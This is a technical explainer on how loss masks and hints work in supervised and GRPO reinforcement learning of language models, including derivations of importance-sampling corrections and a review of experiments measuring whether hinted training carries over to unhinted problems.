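# Loss masking and hints in language model training: what the model keeps when the hints are removed

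## What a loss mask excludes from training and what it leaves in context

A loss mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a training text. It determines which of a language model's predictions count towards its training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Developers use masks because a model has to read a lot of text that it doesn't need to write, such as the user's question, a page from a search engine, or the output of a program. A developer may also add a hint, such as the opening lines of a worked solution or a written procedure, so that the model succeeds at tasks it would otherwise fail, and then release the model without the hint. Developers usually mask the hint, so the model never learns to write it. But the model still reads the hint while it learns everything else, so how much of that learning survives without the hint is an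 open question.

### Training on examples and training on rewards

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It generates text by sampling one of these tokens, appending it to the sequence and repeating. We write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to token $z_t$ after all the tokens before it. Training changes $\theta$ to make chosen tokens, called target tokens, more or less probable in the contexts where they occurred.

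In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a good answer, and training raises the probability of each answer token given everything before it. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries, and masked the prompt so that only the reasoning and the query contributed to the loss.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In the version most relevant here, a program checks the result and returns a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Verma (2026) says in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that fine-tuning teaches form, while a reward checked by a program such as a unit test teaches judgment.

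Each rollout then needs an advantage, a number that compares its reward with some baseline. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$ and computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\varepsilon},$$

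where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

Hints are mostly a remedy for cases where every rollout fails. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, collected 595 mathematics problems on which a 7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 of its attempts. Plain GRPO learns almost nothing from such problems, because the advantages are zero when every rollout fails. A hint that lets even a few rollouts succeed makes the advantages nonzero.

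### The masked loss, token by token

Put the question, the hint and the response into one sequence. The masked policy-gradient loss for a group of rollouts, in its simplest form, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(z_{i,t}\mid z_{i,<t}).$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is token $t$ in sequence $i$, counting from the start of the prompt, and $z_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The mask value $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a target token and 0 for any other. The advantage $A_i$ is the same for every token of a rollout, and $G$ is the number of rollouts. Dividing by the number of target tokens, $\sum_t m_{i,t}$, turns the inner sum into an average. With a single sequence and $A_i=1$, the formula is the masked loss of supervised fine-tuning.

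Working versions of GRPO replace the logarithm with the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. They clip this ratio so that no single update goes too far, and most add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Before the first weight change, the ratio and the logarithm have the same gradient, so the simple form is enough to show what the mask does. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention for a model that calls a search engine in the middle of an answer, with 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for tokens from retrieved passages.

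In a toy example, the question $x$ is "17 × 6", the hint $h$ is "split 17", and the model's response $y$ is "60 + 42 = 102". Each word, number or symbol counts as one token.

| Token | Part | Mask | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | question | 0 | none |
| × | question | 0 | none |
| 6 | question | 0 | none |
| split | hint | 0 | none |
| 17 | hint | 0 | none |
| 60 | response | 1 | log-probability of "60" given $x$, $h$ |
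| + | response | 1 | log-probability of "+" given $x$, $h$, "60" |
| 42 | response | 1 | log-probability of "42" given $x$, $h$, "60 +" |
| = | response | 1 | log-probability of "=" given $x$, $h$, "60 + 42" |
| 102 | response | 1 | log-probability of "102" given $x$, $h$, "60 + 42 =" |

If the hint tokens had a mask value of 1, the loss would have two more terms, one for "split" given the question and one for "17" given the question and "split". With a positive advantage, those terms would train the model to write "split 17" itself when given such a question. Masking the hint removes only these two terms. The five remaining terms are still conditioned on $h$.

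In normal use the model will see only "17 × 6". Suppose it gives "60" a probability of 0.90 as the next token with the hint and 0.05 without it. The update raises the first probability. The second does not appear in the formula, but it may well change too, because the same weights produce both. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, call this kind of transfer back-generalization. The mask does nothing to cause it. Agrawal and colleagues write that masking guidance "restricts which tokens receive gradient, but does not change what they condition on".

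Transfer to the question without the hint should be less likely when the hint gives away more of the solution. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the advice "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that contains the factored expression. The model could have thought of factoring without help. The factored expression, however, is the critical step, so correct rollouts that follow from it depend largely on the hint and are unlikely to help the model when the hint is removed.

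### Gradients through a masked hint

Training on the unmasked tokens can also change how the model processes a masked hint. A transformer (the standard architecture for language models) turns each token into a series of internal vectors, and later positions draw on those vectors through attention. In the toy case, the probability of "60" depends on the vectors for "split" and "17". The gradient, which gives the direction of weight change that would make "60" more probable, therefore includes changes to how the model computes those two vectors.

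*EKLAV* (2026) describes how this works when a student model reads reasoning text written by a teacher model. A masked reasoning token has no next-token loss of its own, but the derivative of the answer's loss with respect to that token's internal representation can still be nonzero, because the attention layers above connect them. Kakkar and colleagues, who mask tool output, write that gradients "flow only through the model's own reasoning, tool invocations, and final SQL". This correctly describes which predictions the loss scores, but gradients can also flow through the representations of the masked tool output. The model therefore still learns from a masked hint, including how to read similar hints.

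However, the hint is fixed text, so no gradient flows through the choice of its words. *EKLAV* also notes that the existence of the pathway does not show that the finished model depends on the reasoning it generates.

A loss mask can be confused with an attention mask or a stop-gradient, both of which would cut the hint off more thoroughly. An attention mask hides a token from later positions, which changes the model's predictions there. A stop-gradient lets later positions use the token's vectors but blocks gradients from flowing back through them. Under a loss mask alone, later positions can still use the hint, and gradients from their losses still flow back through its vectors.

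### In the context or out of it, a target or not

Methods that train with hints fall into four groups, depending on whether the hint is in the context during the update and whether the model is trained to predict the hint.

| | Hint is not a target | Hint is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in the context | prompt hints; masked solution prefixes; retrieved passages and tool output | solution prefixes that count as part of the response; teacher reasoning in ordinary fine-tuning |
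| Not supplied in the context | hints deleted before the update; context distillation | the model learns to write the hint from the question |

The top-left cell holds the masked hint. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the loss conditions every response token on both $x$ and $h$, and $h$ is empty at test time. Setlur and colleagues take a correct solution, found by repeatedly sampling the base model, and append its first tokens to the problem, always masking them. They also train on the original problems, so their full objective includes some terms without the prefix, but on a hard problem those terms stay close to zero until the model starts to succeed without the prefix.

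Retrieved passages and tool output are masked from the loss and left in context in the same way as hints, but the model's reliance on them matters much less because the search engine will still be there when people use the model. The training is meant to teach the model to read search results well, but learning to read hints doesn't help a model that will never get one after training.

Solution prefixes are hard to classify because some methods mask them and others train on them. A trainer can put the prefix in the prompt or at the start of the response, and if its mask value is 0, the loss contains the same terms either way. *ADHint* (2025) copies the beginning of a teacher's reasoning into the rollout and lets the gradient act on it, adjusting the gradient's strength for each hint token according to a measure of entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. Since "trained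 with solution prefixes" can describe either approach, one has to check the loss to tell whether the model learned to write the prefix. The loss also needs checking in supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning, because the standard recipe makes the reasoning a target, while *EKLAV* masks it.

In the bottom-left cell, the model uses the hint to generate a response, and the hint is removed from the context before the update. This cell also includes context distillation, which trains a model to behave without some context as it does with that context.

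In the remaining case, the model learns to write the hint itself. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tried this on physics problems. The model wrote a section describing the problem's setup, which served as the hint, and that section was scored during training. The sections improved from 0.29 to 0.45 on a strict measure of content, but the overall score was 0.03 below the control. Once the model has written the section, it becomes context for the tokens that follow, so the main difference from *ADHint* is where the text comes from.

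### Masked hints and removed hints

The two cells on the left of the table are different operations, though writers naturally describe both as "masked from the update". The model never learns to write the hint in either case, but the updates act on different probabilities. In the toy rollout, the five target tokens and the advantage are the same for both. With a masked hint, the first term is the log-probability of "60" given "17 × 6 split 17", so the update acts on the 0.90. With a removed hint, it is the log-probability of "60" given "17 × 6", so the update acts on the 0.05, which is the probability that will matter in use.

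Removing the hint makes the training data off-policy, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the one under training. The response came from a model that could see the hint, so its tokens might be ones that the model would rarely have produced without it. *Beacon* (2026), which applies hints to visual reasoning, deletes the hint from the prompt of the policy under training but keeps it in the context of the old policy, whose probability is the denominator of the GRPO ratio. For the toy token "60", that ratio starts at 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06, so the token receives only a small part of its normal weight. Agrawal and colleagues derive the same ratio from importance sampling, the standard statistical correction for data from the wrong distribution.

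*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) samples one set of rollouts from the plain question and uses them for the main objective. If every first-round attempt at a problem fails, it reveals the first part of the reference solution and samples again, using the guided prompt only to generate candidate responses. In the simplest setting, it accepts a guided response if that response earns a higher reward than every unguided rollout for the same problem.

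When an author reports that hints were "masked", the response may or may not still be conditioned on them. The response terms in the loss show which is true. The mask values alone don't, because they are the same for the response whether the hints stay in context or are removed.

### Testing for internalisation

A model has internalised a behaviour if it shows the behaviour without the scaffold, meaning any help that training placed in its context. The direct test is to remove the scaffold and measure the model's unaided score. Many researchers also report the gap, which is the aided score minus the unaided one. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) train agents with written skills and define the gap as success with the skill minus success without it. They interpret a positive gap as dependence on the skill and a gap near zero as internalisation.

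Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, measured such a gap for a method that puts the first half of the reference solution in the prompt. They tested the trained models on their own training questions, using pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Without the hint, pass@8 fell by 27.34% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 10.83% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Le and colleagues conclude that the models had come to depend on the hint. The drop shows that much of the hinted performance does not carry over, but half a solution makes a question easier for any model. On hard problems in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a full solution prefix raised the average reward from 0.091 to 0.790 without any change to the weights. Attributing a gap to training therefore requires knowing how large it was before training.

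Kakkar and colleagues report both. Their scaffold is a set of database tools, and the scores are percentages of 1,534 test questions.

| | Without tools | With tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.69 | 71.71 | 2.02 |
| After reinforcement learning with tools | 70.14 | 73.66 | 3.52 |

Training widened the gap, adding 1.95 points with the tools and 0.45 points (about seven questions) without them. This is a good result for a system that will always have its tools. If a hint took the place of the tools, the same pattern would mean that training had mostly taught the model to use the hint.

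A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The gap between aided and unaided scores is zero whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.1. A gap can also shrink because the aided score fell. A model that drops from 0.7 to 0.45 with the hint and stays at 0.4 without it has cut its gap from 0.3 to 0.05 without learning anything useful. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Beyond Gain* when they asked which written skills a model could do without. Their filtered collection included 82 skills whose tasks the model passed perfectly both with and without the skill, and 18 where it scored zero both ways, so the gap was zero for all 100.

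Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the gap between a model's scores with and without a skill can distinguish skills where both scores are low from skills where both are high. Any measure that equals zero whenever the two scores are equal is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a rule that depends only on that measure must give the same verdict in both cases. Running each task more often does not help, because more runs only confirm that the scores are equal. A published rule that drops a skill when the absolute gap is below 0.10 would have dropped 57.5% of the skills in the group where the model did badly both with and without them. The study did not involve scaffolded training, but the same argument applies there.

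A high unaided score isn't conclusive either, since the task may never have needed the skill. Wang and colleagues trust a high score only if some other model gains more than 0.1 from the skill on the same task. Only 52.6% of the tasks with an unaided score of at least 0.8 passed this check.

Even a high unaided score on a suitable task doesn't show that the scaffold helped, because the model may have learned just as much from the same tasks without it. Testing this requires a comparison with a model trained without the scaffold. *What Outcome RL Buys* made this comparison using setup descriptions in the prompt, which were faded out during training. The model used the hint while it was present, and the share of setup claims it stated rose from 55% to 92%. Hinted rollouts also scored 0.13 higher early on. By the end, the model trained with hints scored 0.09 points above its control, with a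 95% confidence interval from −1.38 to +1.75, so there was no detectable lasting benefit. The hint outperformed a content-free checklist of the same length on only one benchmark.

The choice of baseline can change whether training with skills appears to help. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Lin and colleagues list two methods that train with skills and test without them, with success rates of 85.9% and 90.6%. Both beat plain GRPO without skills, at 77.6%, but neither beats GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method without skills, at 90.8%. To isolate the effect of a scaffold such as these skills, a comparison has to keep the algorithm, tasks and amount of training fixed and change only what is in the context.

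## What a model is being optimised for when its hints are masked

Training with a masked hint raises the model's success rate on prompts that contain the hint. People will use the model on prompts without the hint, and the success rates on the two kinds of prompt have different gradients. Agrawal and colleagues call this the off-context problem and argue that masking the hint does not fix it.

### The hinted and unhinted objectives

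Let $x$ be a question and $g(x)$ the same question with a hint added. Write $R(x,y)$ for the 0-or-1 reward that a response $y$ earns. The success rate that matters in normal use is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)],$$

where the outer expectation averages over questions and the inner one over the model's responses. A method that samples its rollouts from $g(x)$, and also conditions the update on $g(x)$, maximises a different quantity:

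$$J^{\text{guide}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g(x))}[R(x,y)].$$

The reward is the same in both, because the hint doesn't change which answer is correct. Only the prompt differs.

Masking the hint leaves it in the context of every response token, so the GRPO ratio for each of those tokens is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})},$$

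where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the rollout. The hint sits in the context above and below the line. For the toy token "60", the ratio starts at 0.90/0.90, and the unhinted probability of 0.05 doesn't enter it.

Some researchers consider this an advantage. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* describes using the same hinted prompt for sampling and for the loss as a design principle common to hint methods. This keeps training on-policy, so it avoids the unstable corrections that off-policy data need. But the training is on-policy for the hinted objective, and its effect on the unhinted objective is an open question.

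### When the objectives favour opposite policies

Agrawal and colleagues give an example with one question and two ways of answering it. A shortcut always works with the hint and never works without it. A robust method works with probability $\beta$ in either case. If the model takes the shortcut with probability $s$, then

$$J(s)=(1-s)\beta,\qquad J^{\text{guide}}(s)=s+(1-s)\beta.$$

Suppose $\beta=0.6$. A model that always uses the robust method scores 0.6 with or without the hint, and one that always takes the shortcut scores 1 with the hint and 0 without it. Training on the hinted objective pushes $s$ towards 1, so the training reward rises from 0.6 to 1 while the score without the hint falls from 0.6 to 0.

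The example assumes that the model takes the shortcut equally often with and without the hint, because $s$ sets both rates. A real model can respond differently when the hint is present, so it might learn to take the shortcut only then, and its unaided score would stay at 0.6. The harm in this example therefore comes from the shortcut carrying over completely to problems without the hint. Useful behaviour could carry over in the same way.

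In PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues train on the sum of the two objectives. They prove that any policy that maximises the sum also maximises $J$, provided that the model can represent a policy that writes, with probability 1, the correct solutions from which the prefixes are taken. Such a policy would score 1 on every question with or without the hint, so any policy that maximises the sum must maximise both objectives.

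The toy example does not meet this condition, because no value of $s$ gives an unaided score above $\beta$. With $\beta=0.4$, the sum is $s+0.8(1-s)$, which is largest at $s=1$, so even training on both prompts would select the shortcut. A large network may come much closer to meeting the condition. However, the theorem describes only the result of perfect optimisation, and a real training run may stop long before that. Setlur and colleagues also note that the gradients during training differ from those of standard reinforcement learning.

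### Correcting the update for the hint

Off-Context GRPO (OC-GRPO), the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, samples responses with the hint but aims the update at $J$. It relies on importance sampling. For any quantity $f(y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid g(x))}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid g(x))}f(y)\right]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[f(y)].$$

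The denominator cancels the probability of sampling $y$ with the hint, and the numerator replaces it with the probability of $y$ without the hint. The identity holds only if every response that could matter without the hint has some chance of being sampled with it.

Two earlier papers used the same ratio as OC-GRPO. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used it for hints that GPT-4o wrote from reference solutions. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it for hints that list the model's own earlier wrong answers. OC-GRPO adds an analysis of which rollouts gain and lose credit.

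Let $p$ be the success rate on a question without the hint and $q$ the rate with it, both measured before the weights change. Write $P(y)$ for the probability of a response without the hint and $Q(y)$ for its probability with the hint, so that a hinted rollout gets the weight $P(y)/Q(y)$. Among hinted rollouts that succeed, response $y$ occurs with probability $Q(y)/q$. Their average weight is therefore

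$$\lambda_+=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{Q(y)}{q}\cdot\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\frac{p}{q},$$

and the same calculation for failures gives $\lambda_-=(1-p)/(1-q)$. This is the paper's Lemma 1. A useful hint makes $q$ larger than $p$, so on average the correction shrinks the credit for successes and enlarges the penalty for failures.

If $p=0.05$ and $q=0.5$, the multiplier is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for successes and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for failures. If the advantage is the reward minus $q$, the multiplier changes a success's advantage from +0.5 to an average of +0.05 and a failure's from −0.5 to −0.95. In a group of 16 rollouts with eight successes, the successes have a total weight of 0.4 and the failures have 7.6.

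These are averages, and individual rollouts can differ a lot. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that $|a\cdot b|\le\|a\|\,\|b\|$. If the hint only suggests starting from $\|a-b\|^2\ge 0$ and the model works out the rest, the response is almost as likely without the hint and keeps most of its credit. If the hint contains the whole proof and the model copies it, the weight is close to zero.

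### When unaided success is rare

Hints are most useful on questions where $p$ is close to zero, but on those questions the correction removes nearly all the credit for success. With $q$ fixed at 0.5, as $p$ approaches 0, the success multiplier falls towards 0 and the failure multiplier rises towards 2. Agrawal and colleagues point out that failures still produce an update, so learning can continue.

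On average, though, the update from failures also shrinks. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own responses to a prompt, is always zero. If nearly all those responses are failures, the average over failures must itself be close to zero. Adding the success and failure parts of the corrected gradient gives

$$p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big]=\nabla_\theta\,p,$$

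which is the gradient that unhinted sampling would give on average, before any division by the standard deviation. The hint therefore adds nothing to the expected signal. It changes how often the model sees a success.

For example, suppose the model succeeds with probability $p=0.001$ without the hint and $q=0.5$ with it. A group of 16 unhinted rollouts contains a success about 1.6% of the time. A hinted group almost always contains several, each with an average weight of 0.002. Hints therefore replace a rare, large contribution with small ones in nearly every group. The failures also change the model's parameters, in directions that cancel only over many samples. If $p$ is zero, the expected gradient is also zero.

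The analysis by Nath and colleagues has the same limit. Under simplifying assumptions, their method improves on plain GRPO by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)^k$ times the average advantage of the hinted rollouts, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the question without a hint and $k$ is the number of unhinted attempts that must all fail before it gets one. For $k=16$ and a fixed advantage, this amount peaks at $p \approx 0.06$ and is zero at $p=0$. This suggests that hints help most on questions the model can occasionally solve alone.

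Tang and colleagues change the weights to keep more of the signal. They pass each token's ratio $r$ through the function $r/(r+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. The gradient of the token's log-probability then has the multiplier $\gamma r/(r+\gamma)^2$. With an illustrative $\gamma=0.1$, the multiplier is 0.083 for a token with a ratio of 1 and 0.23 for the toy token "60", whose ratio is 0.05/0.90. A token that depended heavily on the hint therefore gets nearly three times the multiplier of one that didn't depend on it at all, which is the opposite of what Lemma 1 describes. So a method can use the corrected ratio in its loss without discounting hint-dependent text.

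### The version that runs in training

Lemma 1 and the proof that the correction is unbiased both treat the response as a single unit. The correct weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. In training, however, OC-GRPO applies each token's ratio only to that token, and clips it.

If a hint makes every token in a 200-token response slightly more likely, so that each ratio is 0.98, the product is about 0.018 and the exact correction would remove almost all the credit. The per-token version still gives each token a weight of 0.98. It discounts successes strongly only where the hint has a large effect on particular tokens.

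*When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) explains the limitation for a different kind of assisted sampling. A per-token ratio corrects the choice of each token given the text before it, but it doesn't correct for the fact that the assisted model also wrote that earlier text. A full correction needs cumulative ratios over the entire response.

Agrawal and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased, with a variance that depends on the length of the hint and not on the length of the response. However, they prove these properties for two different estimators. The unbiasedness proof uses the product of token ratios over the whole response, while the variance proof covers the ratio for one response token and assumes that each hint token changes the response token's log-probability by at most $\eta$. With $n$ hint tokens, the variance of the context part of the ratio is at most $e^{2n\eta}-1$, or about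 6.4 for a 100-token hint with $\eta=0.01$. The bound is a reason to use short hints, but it doesn't cover the variance of a full response-level correction.

Clipping takes the training version further from the theory. OC-GRPO keeps the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 and uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms. In a successful rollout, a token with a ratio above 1.2 therefore contributes no gradient, even though the model is more likely to write it without the hint. In a failed rollout, tokens with ratios below 0.8 contribute no gradient, while those above 1.2 keep their full, enlarged penalty.

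Nath and colleagues found that clipping made their hinted training diverge after about 50 steps, and they removed it. Agrawal and colleagues kept clipping and completed their runs. The studies used different data and hints, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

Both groups do report problems with removing the hint from the update while treating the rollouts as if the model had produced them without it. This puts the plain question in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Nath and colleagues found this unstable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the gradients grew early in training and the reward eventually collapsed. They label this run "masked", but the update removes the hint from the context entirely, so the collapse isn't evidence about ordinary masked hints.

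### Experiments with and without the correction

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 595 problems that it had always failed. They included each problem both alone and with the first part of a solution as a hint. They varied the hint's length in steps of 20% of the solution and used the shortest one that gave at least one success in eight attempts. Training ran for four epochs with 16 rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. They repeated the experiment with models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, using one seed and a separate set of hard problems for each. They tested the models without hints on problems from AIME (an American mathematics competition), Gaokao2023 (from the Chinese university entrance exam) and OmniMath (olympiad problems).

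They also reimplemented three methods that keep the hint in the context during the update. POPE puts a solution prefix in the prompt, BREAD selects prefixes during training, and PrefixRL places the prefix at the start of the response and masks it. The scores below are pass@1 percentages. "Tests" is the average over the three benchmarks, and "hard" is the score on the hard training problems, again without hints.

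| Method | 7B tests | 3B tests | 1.5B tests | 7B hard | 3B hard | 1.5B hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| OC-GRPO, fixed hints | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

OC-GRPO had the best test average at every model size, and at 7B it beat plain GRPO by 3.9 points. About two thirds of that gain came from Gaokao2023, where the score rose from 44.0 to 51.6 (the standard deviations across seeds were 3.2 and 2.3). The gains on AIME and OmniMath were 1.6 and 2.3 points. OC-GRPO and POPE tied at 51.4 on pass@16.

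The paper tests masking the guidance with PrefixRL. Training with the masked prefix scored 0.6 points above plain GRPO at 7B, 0.1 below at 3B and 1.2 below at 1.5B. BREAD also fell below plain GRPO at both smaller sizes, by 0.8 and 0.1 points, but POPE stayed above it at every size. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less able to carry learning over from hinted prompts. The pattern is consistent with this, but differences of 0.1 points from one seed are not evidence of harm. None of the runs trained the model to write the hint, so they can't isolate the effect of the mask.

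Comparing OC-GRPO with POPE tests the correction most directly, because the two use the same prompts and training settings but different ratios. OC-GRPO leads by 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 points, from the largest model to the smallest. A version of OC-GRPO that selects hints during training leads BREAD by 1.3, 1.7 and 1.4 points. These consistent leads are better evidence for the correction than the drops below plain GRPO.

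The scores on the hard problems are less favourable to the theory. These problems came with hints in training, so the mismatch between objectives should matter most there. Yet POPE, with no correction, raised unaided success on them to 6.8% at 7B, against 6.2% for OC-GRPO. At 3B, POPE reached 6.1% and OC-GRPO only 1.3%, barely above plain GRPO. What the models learned from hinted prompts clearly carried over to the same questions without hints. Some of the gain may have come from memorising particular answers, since POPE's lead disappeared on the tests. If the correction removed most of the credit for successes, that would also explain OC-GRPO's low score at 3B.

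The gains were weaker when Agrawal and colleagues replaced solution prefixes with written hints. A 7B model trained with fixed hints scored below one trained with plain GRPO on three of five benchmarks. When the hints were selected during training, the model scored 0.4 to 3.8 points higher than plain GRPO on all five.

The correction also doesn't make it safe to give hints on every question. Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with the corrected ratio. Its average pass@1 over seven benchmarks was 51.0% when they gave hints only after every unhinted attempt had failed, and 41.0% when they always gave hints. Training with plain GRPO gave 49.3%.

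### How much learning reaches the plain question

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to estimate how well hinted success will transfer. It defines hint reliance, $\rho_c$, as the average of $\log(Q(y)/P(y))$ over correct hinted responses, and proves that

$$p\ge q\,e^{-\rho_c}.$$

The bound is closely related to Lemma 1, since the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. With $p=0.05$ and $q=0.5$, hint reliance must be at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3. But $p$ and $q$ describe the same model at the same point in training. If training raises $q$ and the correct responses also come to rely more on the hint, the bound may not rise. The working version of the measure also divides by response length, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly.

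Le and colleagues try to carry the hint's effect over to plain questions with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal vectors at one layer. They train the model's weights on both hinted and plain questions. They train the vector to make responses sampled with the hint more probable, given the plain question, relative to those sampled without it. The vector stays in place in normal use. They report average pass@8 gains of 2.60% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.21% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Because the same vector is used for every question, it can carry over a general way of working but can't supply the particular step that a hint gave away.

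For ordinary masked hints, transfer has to come through the shared weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that raises $q$ changes $p$ by about $\eta\,\nabla p\cdot\nabla q$. If the model were a lookup table with separate entries for each prompt, this product would be zero, which is why Setlur and colleagues say such transfer is impossible in the tabular case. In the shortcut example the product is $-\beta(1-\beta)$, so every step that raises $q$ lowers $p$. In a neural network the product can have either sign.

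The same approximation shows when an uncorrected update might be better. Let $a$ be the average log-probability gradient over correct unhinted responses, and $b$ the equivalent for correct hinted ones, so that $\nabla p=pa$ and $\nabla q=qb$. A corrected step raises $p$ by about $\eta p^2|a|^2$, and a hinted step changes it by $\eta pq\,(a\cdot b)$. The hinted step raises $p$ faster whenever

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|^2}>\frac{p}{q}.$$

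At $p=0.05$ and $q=0.5$ the threshold is 0.1, and at $p=0.001$ it is only 0.002. So on the hardest questions, even weak alignment between the two gradients favours leaving the hint in the context. If the alignment is negative, the hinted step lowers $p$. Real optimisers rescale gradients, so the threshold is only a rough guide. The value of $a\cdot b$ depends on the network, the question and the hint, so the objectives and the mask don't determine it.

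## Reinforcement learning with hints on hard problems, tested without hints

Several groups have trained models with hints on mathematics problems that the models rarely or never solve, then tested them without hints to measure how much of the learning carries over. These models usually beat models trained with plain GRPO. The reason is less clear, because a hint both points the model towards a solution and lets it learn from successes it would not otherwise have had.

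### When every rollout fails

For a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ rollouts, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures, as GRPO needs, is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G,$$

which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. With eight rollouts, the chance is 0.8% at $p=0.001$ and 99.2% at $p=0.5$. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* reports how many problems never produced a correct rollout in a whole run of plain GRPO. The share was 40.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B.

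In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried several other ways to find the missing successes with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Rewarding higher entropy and loosening the clipping limit both made the model's output much more random without making more problems solvable. Optimising pass@k directly did worse than ordinary training, since it also needs an occasional success to learn from.

Adding easy problems to the training set also hurt performance on the hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. This fell to 8.2% when the training set also contained 256 easy problems, and to 2.2% with 1,000 easy ones. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns reward while progress on the others stalls.

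### Prefixes from the model's own solutions

PrefixRL, the method of Setlur and colleagues, takes its hints from the model's own solutions, which took a lot of compute to find. They selected 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and appended each prefix to the problem separately. The model then trained on the 3,000 prefixed problems, with the loss masked on the prefixes, and on the 1,000 originals.

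Accuracy tends to rise suddenly as the prefix gets longer. On five example problems, it stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, such as the use of a particular lemma, and then jumped.

On the original problems without prefixes, the 8B model scored more than 45 percentage points above the strongest baseline, a model fine-tuned on the same solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. A 4B Qwen model scored 30 points above its strongest baseline. Both comparisons use equal compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. The unhinted baseline was REINFORCE with the group's mean reward subtracted, which resembles GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. At equal compute, it improved only slowly, even with 64 rollouts per problem.

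Memorised answers can't fully explain the gains, because the 8B model also improved on held-out tests. Its pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, another competition. But Setlur and colleagues don't say which model the lower scores belong to, and their introduction gives a gain of only 12% on AIME over the fine-tuned baseline. So the 23-point rise on AIME may overstate the benefit over other training methods.

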